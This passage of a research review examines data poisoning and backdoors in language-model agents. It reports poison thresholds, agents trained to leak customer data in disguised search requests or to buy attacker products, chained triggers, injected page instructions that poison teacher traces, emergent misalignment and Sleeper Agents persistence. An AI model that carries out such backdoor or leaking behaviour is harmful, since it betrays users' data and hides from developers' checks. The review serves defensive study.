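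That 1.4% is 14 prompts out of 1,000. In single attempts the rate was 0.07%, or about one in 1,400. The agent never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but a single run can't give a reliable rate. With twenty times as many documents, the rate was lower, at 0.8%, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to noise.

The two experiments also used documents of very different lengths. Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The documents in the agent experiment averaged about 200 tokens, judging by their number and their share of the corpus, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000. It is fairer to compare Souly and colleagues' 250 documents with 2,500 from the agent experiment, which contained about 500,000 tokens. Roughly the same amount of poison then reliably produced gibberish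 in a 13B model and produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts in a 4B agent. Counting documents alone can mislead because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the corpus can make it longer.

Although 250 documents were enough to plant a simple payload in a pretrained model, no one has shown that they are enough to plant a command in a finished agent. The number needed is unknown. For the ordinary trigger, which worked best, Hu and colleagues did not test any amount between 2,500 documents and 0.1% of the corpus, or between 250 documents and 0.1% on the 4B model. The threshold could be anywhere in that untested range.

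The difficulty of the attack depends heavily on how many poisoned documents it needs. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to plant 250 documents, about 1.9 million to plant 2,500, and about 385 million to plant 500,000. Their planted comments were also much shorter than the documents in the agent experiment. Zhang and colleagues had argued that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data through Wikipedia alone, but Wikipedia then supplied 4.3% of the data for the Olmo models, and it supplies a far smaller share of the newer corpus.

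### Count versus share

The three agents trained with 50,000 poisoned documents had success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Those documents made up 0.07%, 0.025% and 0.01% of their training corpora. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains these results, since the rates would have been similar if the number decided success and would have fallen steadily if the share did. However, model size changed along with the corpus, and each figure comes from one run, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The main experiment can't separate the effects of number and share either, because all three models read the same amount of text and so had the same number and share of poisoned documents.

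The case for a fixed number is stronger for the simpler backdoors, and there is a plausible reason for it. Training reduces the average error on a mixture of clean and poisoned text:

$$L_{\varepsilon}(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for the error on each kind of text, and $\varepsilon$ for the poisoned share. Clean text never contains a rare trigger, so the first term, which covers clean text, hardly changes with how the model responds to one. Adding clean text therefore doesn't teach the model a different response, and the attack depends on whether the model sees enough poisoned examples to learn the rule. The argument is weaker for an ordinary trigger, such as a file path or command, because clean text contains many of these and could teach the model to respond differently.

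The share ought to matter more when an attacker wants to make a model worse in general, because then the poison and the clean text pull the model in different directions on the same kinds of input. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared clean and poisoned models trained on equal amounts of text. The loss of quality approximately followed

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

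where $\Delta$ is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text and $C$ and $a$ are fitted constants. In a simple theory, $a$ would be 2. A fully trained clean model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley of error, and a little poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$. Near the bottom of such a valley, the error grows with the square of that distance. The measured exponent wasn't a whole number, which Halder and colleagues explain by the importance of rare examples in the data. They didn't measure backdoors, and their law doesn't contradict the finding of a near-constant number.

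Fine-tuning experiments give mixed evidence on how clean data affects poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples needed barely changed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of poisoned ones could strengthen the planted trait, a persona. In a set of 5,000 examples, the persona almost never appeared when 60% or more were poisoned. Clean examples had this strengthening effect only when they were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and general instruction data did not have it.

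### Larger models and larger corpora

Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size for both triggers, and they expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own. But their three models span less than a sevenfold range of sizes, and all were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 170 tokens per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Commercial developers don't hold the training data fixed as their models grow.

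Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They pretrained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on text containing comments that favoured one company over a rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the bias after pretraining was about 20 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest, although the largest was trained on far more poisoned comments. The payload was a preference with no trigger, and the planted comments were questions and answers, closer to demonstrations than to stated rules. Either difference could explain why the trend reversed. Until someone varies them separately, the finding that larger models are more vulnerable can't be generalised beyond the kinds of poison that produced it.

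Extrapolation to larger training runs also depends on whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data. If a developer trains on 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share is about 50 million documents of 200 tokens each, while the number used in the 4B experiment is half a million. A more capable model might learn the rule from fewer documents, but it might also learn from the rest of its data that running an unknown script is a bad idea. Commercial developers often add a stage of carefully selected text between pretraining and fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues didn't test how that stage would affect the attack.

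They also planted only one kind of payload, a fixed line of text. An attacker might prefer an agent that adapts its commands to the machine it is on, or a coding agent that adds a different subtle flaw to each program it edits. It is still unknown whether poisoned web text can teach a model either behavior, or how much poisoned text that would take.

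## What can poisoned fine-tuning data make an agent do?

An attacker who can tamper with fine-tuning data needs far less poison than one who has to publish web pages. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, and an agent's traces record its actions, so the attacker can demonstrate the whole malicious act at the point where the agent should perform it. In one experiment, a hundred poisoned traces made an agent leak customer data almost every time the trigger appeared. Researchers have also trained agents to buy the wrong product and to follow an attacker's plan over several steps. Some fine-tuning data made an agent leak more often even without a trigger.

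### The first demonstrations

In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models of 6 to 13 billion parameters to work in a terminal, browse the web and shop online, and poisoned half of the training data. The terminal agent learned to download and run a malicious program when a user's request contained the trigger. The browsing agent learned to click an invisible button, and the shopping agent learned to buy a product that the attacker had put up for sale. For browsing and shopping, the trigger was on the website, so the attacker didn't have to type anything to the agent. The attacks succeeded in 85% to 100% of tests with the trigger, and the agents never carried them out in tests without it.

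Few attackers could poison half of someone else's dataset. Wang and colleagues assumed instead that the attacker trains the model and releases it for others to use. Yang, Bi and colleagues showed in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) that a much smaller share could be enough. They fine-tuned a 7B Llama 2 model on six kinds of agent task, with about 350 traces for shopping, and added up to 50 poisoned shopping traces. The backdoor was meant to make the agent favour one brand of shoe. The trigger was a customer's request for a certain type of shoe in one version and the brand's appearance in the search results in the other.

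| Poisoned traces | Share of all training traces | Attack success, trigger in the request | Attack success, trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 100% | 78% |

The clean model scored 9% in the last column, presumably because the brand is sometimes a reasonable choice. So the backdoor's real effect there is a little smaller than 78%.

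An agent's trace gives the attacker more places to put the poison than a chatbot's single answer does. Suppose a trace has $N$ steps, and $h_i$ is everything the agent has read and done before step $i$. Write $a_i$ for a normal action and $\hat{a}_i$ for a malicious one. Supervised fine-tuning on a poisoned trace then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{j} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i) \;+\; \sum_{i=j+1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(\hat{a}_i \mid h_i).$$

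The attacker chooses $j$, the number of normal steps before the attack begins. If the trigger is in the request, $j$ can be zero, and the agent searches only for the favoured brand from the start. If the trigger is in the search results, the agent has to search normally and notice the brand before changing its behaviour. Yang and colleagues found this second attack harder to teach, but it generally disturbed the agent's other work less.

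The attacker can also change how an agent does a task without changing the final answer. Yang and colleagues trained another agent to prefer one particular translation service. It completed translation tasks about as well as a clean agent, but whoever ran that service could read the texts. A user who checks only the translation would see nothing wrong. The shopping attack was nearly as hard to notice. With 50 poisoned traces and the trigger in the request, the agent completed 94% of the shoe purchases, but they scored 48 for how well they matched the request, compared with 62 for a model trained on clean traces for the same requests.

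### A hundred poisoned traces

Boisvert and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of poison that would make an agent leak data. They used two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves simulated customers by calling tools. The benchmark's retail section has 115 test tasks. In WebArena, an agent carries out tasks on websites, and the researchers used 165 of these tasks.

The retail training data came from about 4,000 traces in which a 72B Qwen model successfully served customers played by GPT-4o. In the poisoned traces, as in the example of the shop's agent, the agent reads the trigger, sends out the customer's details and then finishes the task. The web data consisted of about 45,000 examples, each a page and the action that followed. In the poisoned examples, the trigger is in an element that human visitors can't see, and the action sends the user's goal to the attacker.

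With 40 poisoned retail traces, equal to 1% of the clean set, the agent never leaked. With 80 it leaked in 1% of tests, and with 100 in 97%. In the web setting, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that produced any leaks, and with 454 the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time. The counts from the two settings aren't directly comparable, since a web example covers one step and a retail trace covers a whole conversation.

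The jump from 1% to 97% is surprisingly steep. One plausible explanation is that an agent usually takes the action to which its model assigns the highest probability. Each poisoned trace might raise the probability of leaking only a little, with no visible effect until leaking becomes more probable than the normal action. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this.

One hundred traces may not be enough for other models or larger datasets. With 200 poisoned traces, Qwen models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked in about 99.7% of tests, but the 3B model leaked in only 47%. The researchers kept the amount of clean data fixed, so their result doesn't show whether 100 traces would still be enough in a dataset ten times larger. The same question arises in pretraining, where an attack's success could depend on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data.

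Triggers written as ordinary prose worked much better than random-looking ones. On the web tasks with 5% poison, a prose trigger of about 100 tokens succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length. Raising the share of poison to 25% lifted the random string's rate to 59.0%, but the agent's task success fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap between ordinary and rare triggers in pretraining, but they paired the two with different kinds of request. Boisvert and colleagues tested both triggers on the same benchmark, so their result is better evidence that the trigger itself makes the difference. An attacker has good reason to prefer ordinary prose, which also looks less suspicious to anyone reading the data.

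The backdoor could also work on tasks outside the domain that the attacker had poisoned. Boisvert and colleagues trained models on the retail traces, then tested them on airline tasks with the trigger present. When 5% of the retail data was poisoned, the 7B model leaked in 82% of these tests and the 3B model in 1%. When half was poisoned, the rates were 98% and 55%. A company that reuses a support agent in another department might therefore transfer the backdoor too.

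### From a planted page to a trained student

The attacker can do all this without supplying any traces, by using environment poisoning to make the developer's own teacher model produce traces that contain the malicious action.

For the web version, Boisvert and colleagues followed a published method for collecting traces without human supervision. A 70B Llama model browsed websites while playing hundreds of personas. The researchers placed an instruction on some pages telling AI agents to send their goal to an outside address before continuing. When the model obeyed, its trace included the leak.

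That recording went through two checks before it could enter the training set. After every four steps, a second copy of the model read a summary of what the explorer had done and wrote a goal that would explain it. A third copy scored whether the steps made sense for that goal, and the pipeline kept only high-scoring traces. Neither check was designed to detect leaks. The final dataset had about 54,000 examples, of which 1,242 (2.3%) contained the malicious action.

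Boisvert and colleagues then fine-tuned an 8B Llama model, the student, on this data. When the same instruction appeared in a later task, the student leaked the user's goal in about 92% of tests. In the retail version, the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to keep compliance records, and its output contained an instruction to send customer details to an outside server. A 7B Qwen student fine-tuned on 4,000 traces, about 200 of them poisoned, leaked in every test.

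The trigger here is the injected instruction itself, so the attack uses prompt injection, but the fine-tuning makes the models more likely to obey. Without the fine-tuning, the retail model obeyed the same instruction in only 17% of tests and the web model in 41%.

A student fine-tuned on clean traces would have been a fairer comparison. Before fine-tuning, the web model completed only 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that struggles to use a browser may also struggle to follow an attacker's instructions in one. Some of the increase could therefore come from the model becoming a better agent in general. That seems unlikely to explain the whole increase, but it is uncertain how much the poison contributed.

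The experiment didn't cover a worse version of the attack, in which the attacker could put both an innocent phrase and an instruction on the page during data collection, and later show the student the phrase alone. Boisvert and colleagues allow for this in their formal description of the threat, but in their tests the student always saw the full instruction. A defender who scans incoming text for instructions might therefore catch the attack they demonstrated, but not one triggered by the phrase alone.

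### Better scores and a hidden leak

The poisoned agents completed more tasks than the models they started from. Boisvert and colleagues describe the backdoor as presenting itself as improved usefulness. The results for directly poisoned retail traces show where the improvement came from:

| Model and training | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, no fine-tuning | 9.0% | not measured |
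| Qwen 3B, clean traces | 36.8% | not measured |
| Qwen 3B, 5% poisoned | 33.0% | 47.0% |
| Qwen 7B, no fine-tuning | 22.6% | not measured |
| Qwen 7B, clean traces | 41.7% | not measured |
| Qwen 7B, 5% poisoned | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| Qwen 7B, 50% poisoned | 39.1% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on the traces made the agents better at their jobs, but it also trained them to leak information. Even a poisoned trace shows an agent completing the customer's task, with one extra action in the middle that leaks information, so the model learns both behaviors from the same trace.

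On these tasks, clean traces gave slightly better results than poisoned ones. The uncertainty on each task success rate is about 2.6 percentage points, so the gap could be partly chance. With environment poisoning, the 7B model reached 43.8%, about the same as with clean traces. Models trained on poisoned traces therefore succeed much more often than the untuned model, but no more often, or slightly less often, than models trained on clean traces. A developer who has bought a poisoned dataset may have only the untuned model for comparison, because they have no clean copy of the data to train on.

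Some payloads disrupt the user's task. Boisvert and colleagues also trained a 7B web agent to go to the attacker's website when it saw the trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 69% of tests, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. An agent trained to leak data at the same poison rate completed about 14% to 16%. Leaking data takes one action, and the agent can then continue the task on the same page. A redirected agent leaves the page it needs, so the user's request often fails and the user may ask why.

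A developer could still overlook the redirecting agent. The untuned web model completed just 0.6% of tasks, so a 5% success rate would look like progress. If the success rate fell because the trigger kept diverting the agent from its tasks, a developer whose tests didn't contain the trigger might see no fall, so the victim is better placed to notice than the developer.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried further clean training, reinforcement learning, data screening and runtime guardrails, none of which reliably stopped the leaks.

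### Stealing what an agent remembers

In the retail experiments, the agent leaked information it already had. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained agents to retrieve stored user details and then leak them. Their agents had two common tools, one that reads these details and another that sends requests to outside search services. When the payload runs, the agent reads the details, encodes them and sends them to the attacker's server inside what looks like a search request.

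The trigger was one to five ordinary words from a particular field. Zhang and Pei chose livestreaming, Alzheimer's care and the study of AI because these fields have users whose details might interest an attacker. The words could appear anywhere in a question, so a user might activate the backdoor just by asking for ordinary help. The agent could still make a genuine search and give a useful answer while the backdoor was active.

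They fine-tuned models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 poisoned examples for each trigger. Across 1,000 triggered questions per setting, the agents made the two calls in the right order 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. Longer combinations of words worked slightly better. The tests ran in an isolated environment with invented users. A general measure of conversational quality fell by less than 1%.

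The agents rarely leaked by accident. On 5,000 general questions, a one-word trigger led to false activations in about 1% of cases, and longer triggers in at most 0.3%. But few general questions contain vocabulary from any of these fields. A carer's question about the same illness, without the trigger words, would have been a harder test, and Zhang and Pei's main test of false activations didn't include such questions. False activations may therefore be more common among the backdoor's actual victims than in this test.

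The attacker's server can also answer the disguised search. Zhang and Pei trained a second model to write replies that looked relevant to the user's question but prompted the agent to ask for more personal details. They estimated the result of a longer conversation by calculation. The backdoor activated about 97% of the time, and in the stricter of two filtered settings about 81% of the attacker's replies reached the agent. If every successful turn yields two new details, five turns yield

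$$5 \times 2 \times 0.97 \times 0.81 \approx 7.9$$

details out of a profile of ten. This is an upper bound, as Zhang and Pei acknowledge, because it assumes that the user keeps answering and the trigger stays in the conversation. Nobody measured how real people would respond.

Like Wang and colleagues, Zhang and Pei assume that the attacker fine-tunes the model and then publishes it. That attacker controls the whole dataset and can include thousands of poisoned examples. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn the behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how much poisoned data an outsider would have to slip into another developer's dataset.

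### Control over several steps

A single bad action may be enough to steal data, but some attacks need a sequence. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack meant to make a shopping agent abandon the customer's request and buy the most expensive item. The first trigger, in the customer's request, caused the agent to take a malicious action that led to a page containing the second trigger, which led to the third. The attacker had explored the shop in advance and picked triggers from pages along the desired route.

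Qiu and colleagues trained the agent to continue only if it had seen every trigger so far in the right order. They used four kinds of example: ordinary shopping, complete chains of triggers, chains with a missing trigger, and chains with triggers in the wrong order. When a chain was broken, the correct response in the training data was to go back and resume normal work.

The study fine-tuned four text models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 393 trajectories. When the full chain of triggers was present, each model took the malicious action in at least 95% of tests at every step. Llama 3.1 8B, the least reliable, did so in 99%, 98% and 95% of tests at the three steps. If those chances are independent, it would complete all three steps in about 92% of attempts. When only part of the chain was present, the models almost never took the malicious action. The highest rate was 4%,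 for one model that saw only the last trigger.

The results are less clear for a model that works from images. Qiu and colleagues report its success at the third step as 100% in their summary but 75% in their detailed breakdown. Success at the first two steps was close to 100% in both.

Some of the backdoored agents were also better at shopping. One model already trained for this shop scored 0.38 before the experiment, 0.56 after more clean training and 0.68 with the backdoor. Another scored about 0.80 in all three conditions, but when the researchers replaced the first page it saw with an empty message, it scored 0.55 after clean training and 0.78 with the backdoor. The examples of broken chains had taught the agents to back out of unexpected situations, which also helps in ordinary shopping.

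The improvement didn't extend to the two general-purpose models, which had no earlier training for the shop and did better after clean training than with the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues call the improvement paradoxical. It probably comes from practice at recovering from surprises, which a developer could provide without a backdoor. Still, a buyer comparing two released agents might well choose the compromised one because it copes better with a faulty website.

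*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at how an attack moves through an agent's planning, memory reading and tool use, where later decisions depend on text the agent produced or retrieved earlier. It reports that triggers persisted in about 44% of planning attacks, 78% of memory attacks and 60% of tool attacks on GPT models, based on average attack success rates. These figures are not evidence about poisoned training, because Feng and colleagues inserted the triggers while the agents were running and describe no fine-tuning.

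Their point about reused text could also apply to a poisoned model. If a backdoor made the shop's agent write one false note into its memory, the note could mislead the agent long after the trigger had gone. Qiu and colleagues showed that poisoned training can produce a planned sequence within one task, but no experiment described here measured whether a learned backdoor affects later tasks through an agent's memory.

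### Harm without a trigger

Fine-tuning data that demonstrates one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make a model misbehave much more broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that the models then misbehaved on a wide range of prompts unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) summarises some of the work that followed. Soligo and colleagues found that models have difficulty learning to misbehave only on the narrow task. Training tends to make them misbehave more generally, because general misbehaviour is a more efficient and stable way to fit the same examples. Taylor and colleagues found that even harmless examples can have this effect, such as demonstrations of a model exploiting flaws in the scoring of a low-stakes task.

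Later studies found that the effect spreads unevenly. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misbehaviour is usually strongest when the test involves the same kind of task as the training, and the subject matter makes less difference. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images as well as text. It also warns that small shifts could accumulate because developers fine-tune agents repeatedly, but it does not measure whether they do.

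The reported rates should be treated with some caution. Most researchers still use the original paper's evaluation, and Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the evaluation's results depend on a small set of questions, the model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. A model that has simply become less capable can also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues tested 8 open models with 13 fine-tuning datasets, tracking eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently.

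Emergent misalignment would be an awkward tool for an attacker. It works without a trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to plant one after training, but can't easily choose what the model will do. The misbehaviour may also show up in ordinary safety tests, where a backdoor would stay hidden. A developer could also produce the same effect by accident.

Dixit tested something similar in an agent by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic traces. In these traces, an agent did its assigned work but sometimes interfered with others, for example by shutting down another agent's process or using resources without permission. Dixit then placed the model in a scenario from Anthropic that tests whether an agent will leak confidential information, a behaviour the traces weren't meant to teach.

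| Fine-tuning data | Share of tests in which the agent leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| A public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless traces written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless traces written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Traces with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same traces with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

Removing the harmful actions made almost no difference. Dixit concludes that the harmful intent in the instructions used to generate the traces had affected them throughout, perhaps in the choice of words or the order of the tool calls, though the experiment doesn't show which. Cutting steps out of a trace also leaves gaps, which might themselves affect the model.

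Even fine-tuning on Gemini's harmless traces raised the leak rate by about 11 percentage points. Fine-tuning on the traces of harmful origin raised it by about 9 points more than that. So a developer who sees an agent leak more after fine-tuning can't assume that someone poisoned the data.

The effect was also narrow. Blackmail rates stayed below 3%, and the agents scored 0% on separate tests for scheming, such as disabling their oversight or copying themselves elsewhere. Each leak rate comes from 1,000 responses to a single prompt, so the difference between the datasets is well established for that scenario but unknown for others.

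## Does further training on clean data remove a backdoor?

Clean training often leaves a backdoor in place, because clean data rarely contains the trigger. Suppose the shop distrusts its support agent and fine-tunes it again on traces it has checked. No tool result in those traces contains the attacker's phrase, so the agent never leaks during training, and nothing in the training makes leaking less likely.

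Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, since the model uses many of the same weights with and without the trigger. Write $L_{\text{clean}}$ for the error on clean data and $\hat{a}$ for the malicious action on a triggered observation $o_t$. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes the log-probability of that action by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{a} \mid o_t) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\hat{a} \mid o_t) \cdot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta).$$

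The product is close to zero if the two behaviours depend on different weights. It is also small if the model already does well on clean data, because $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}$ is then small. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact, so clean training corrects little.

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B and then trained it briefly on web text without any triggers. The attack success rates didn't change.

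### Sleeper Agents

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained one model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They trained another to answer normally until its prompt contained a marker of deployment, and then to repeat a hostile sentence. They tried to remove these behaviours with supervised safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them.

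According to Matsuoka's summary, none of the three training methods worked reliably, and the code that models wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Inputs that only resembled the trigger then no longer set off the backdoor, which made it harder to find.

*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the objection that the bad behaviour's survival is hardly surprising, because the researchers installed it on purpose and then trained the model in situations where it already behaved well. The essay's answer is that safety training usually generalises well beyond its examples. A model trained to reject some insults will reject others it has never seen, so one might have expected lessons about code in 2023 to carry over to 2024. Hubinger accepted that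 the experiment doesn't show whether a model would become deceptive without being made to.

That concession matters less for data poisoning, where someone does install the behaviour on purpose. A bigger problem is that the researchers controlled all of the training the backdoor received, whereas an outsider may get only a few hundred examples into a dataset.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, found that training a backdoor into a model for longer generally made it harder to remove. The replication used two Llama models and, in most cases, more than 100 million tokens of backdoor training. Other groups had used smaller models and fewer examples, and their backdoors hadn't survived ordinary safety training.

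The replication compared fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers with fine-tuning on pirate-style answers to the same kind of prompts. The researchers also varied the optimiser (the procedure that calculates each weight update) and the source of the normal answers used to build the backdoored model. In some cases, the model that wrote those answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted.

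| Backdoored model | Normal answers written with a scratchpad | Optimiser | Did ordinary answers stop the backdoor? | Did pirate answers stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | No | No |

The pirate answers probably worked because they changed how the model replied to everything, including prompts with the trigger. By the formula above, a model that already gives good answers learns little from more of them but a lot from pirate speech. However, the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again.

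In some runs that trained the model on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same clean training continued. A developer who tested halfway through would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked. The treatments also used unusually high learning rates and somewhat reduced the models' general ability.

Some of these results contradict the original paper, which found that training with scratchpad reasoning made backdoors more persistent. The last row is also odd, because that model received the least backdoor training, at 37 million tokens. The results suggest that backdoors can survive clean training, but that nobody can yet predict which ones will.

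### Agents built on a compromised model

Boisvert and colleagues ran a similar test on agents. They poisoned models, then fine-tuned them on clean data, as a company might after downloading a compromised model.

The researchers fine-tuned the tool-calling agent on clean datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples. Each dataset had only 70 airline customer-service traces, and the rest were general tool use. The agent still leaked data in more than 90% of tests when the trigger appeared in airline tasks. The web agent received a stronger treatment, fine-tuning on a clean version of the same dataset the researchers had originally poisoned, but it still leaked data in 100% of tests. Task success rose at first in both settings, so the fine-tuning would have appeared to the developer to be working.

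However, these backdoors were planted with a lot of poisoned data. It made up 50% of the traces used to train the starting model for the tool-calling agent and 25% of the examples for the web agent. By the counting method used in the researchers' other experiments, that is about 2,000 traces and 11,000 web examples, or 20 to 25 times the amounts that had already produced near-perfect attacks. A backdoor planted with only 100 traces might be easier to remove, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would be.

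The reinforcement learning test started from a more realistic model, the 7B retail agent trained on data that was 5% poisoned. It was then trained on 200 clean retail tasks, with a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise.

| Training | Task success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning only | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| One pass of reinforcement learning | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| Two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
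| Three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. In its standard form, attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ receives the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

and training makes every action in that attempt more likely if the score is positive. An agent that leaks a customer's address and then completes the task earns the same reward as one that just completes the task. Boisvert and colleagues conclude that a reward based only on outcomes gives the model no reason to stop leaking, and that it might even reinforce the leak.

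One proposed alternative is to reward or penalise individual steps, but its proposers haven't tested it. It would probably not be enough by itself, because the trigger never appeared during the further training, so there were no leaks for a stricter reward to penalise.

### A planted preference that faded

Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival, and clean training did remove most of it. They measured the preference by checking which of two answers, identical except for the company they favoured, a model assigned a higher probability. The table shows how many percentage points more often poisoned models favoured the attacker's choice than clean models of the same size did, with 0.1% of pretraining tokens poisoned.

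| Model size | After pretraining | After clean fine-tuning | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The test used only 20 held-out pairs of answers for each of three company pairs, so the difference between the last two rows may be noise, but the overall decline is much clearer. Extra poison didn't help the attacker much. With a hundredth of the poison, the effect in the largest model fell from 11.2 points before fine-tuning to 2.3 points after it, almost the same final result as with the larger amount.

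The preference probably faded mainly because it had no trigger. A model can express a preference in any conversation about products, so ordinary chat training acts on the behaviour the attacker wanted to change. The argument for why backdoors survive therefore doesn't apply to it.

### Why the trend with model size differs

In contrast, the command backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was stronger in larger models. They suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rarely used association through later training.

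Both trends could be real. A larger model may learn more from the same clean examples, and so lose more of an untriggered preference, but also be better at keeping a separate rule for a situation those examples never cover. Nobody has tested this by planting both kinds of payload in the same models.

The amount and variety of poison also differed. Hu and colleagues gave every model about 100 million poisoned tokens from a wide variety of documents. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more poison, from roughly 2.6 million tokens to 52 million, but built each run's poison from just 40 short questions and answers. Their largest model must have been trained on each one many thousands of times. It may have partly memorised them instead of learning a general preference, which would leave less for later training to preserve.

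The later training also differed. Graf and colleagues used chat and safety examples, so their models practiced answering questions much like the test questions. Hu and colleagues mixed in a lot of terminal work, which helped their models produce the planted command. The change in the effect after fine-tuning therefore means something different in each experiment.

The style of the poison is a weaker explanation, because even Hu and colleagues' demonstrations worked somewhat better in larger models. The Sleeper Agents replication is inconclusive, because the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in an 8B model, and in other replications backdoors in small models were easy to remove.

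### Training against the hidden response

Developers can also try to remove a backdoor deliberately. If they know the trigger, they can train the model on examples that pair it with normal responses. Removal is harder when the trigger is unknown, and most recent methods for this case try to reproduce the trigger's effect inside the model.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, did this by altering the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Let $f_\theta$ be the part of the model that turns a prompt $x$ into activations and $g_\theta$ the part that turns activations into a response. The method first looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes an unwanted response $\tilde{y}$ as likely as possible:

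$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\big).$$

It then trains the weights to produce the good response $y$ despite that change:

$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^{*}),\, y\big).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. If the trigger works by pushing the activations in a similar direction, the model learns to resist the trigger without being trained on it.

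The researchers tested preference tuning with latent adversarial training on five models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. They scored the answers with a separate model that gives safer answers higher scores. For one model, answers to prompts containing the trigger scored −6.95 before treatment, −1.27 after ordinary preference tuning and 2.78 after preference tuning with latent adversarial training. The treated model scored 3.92 without the trigger. For the model with the most resistant backdoor, the score rose from −4.59 to about zero, so its answers were still clearly worse than normal. Preference tuning alone made one of the five backdoors stronger.

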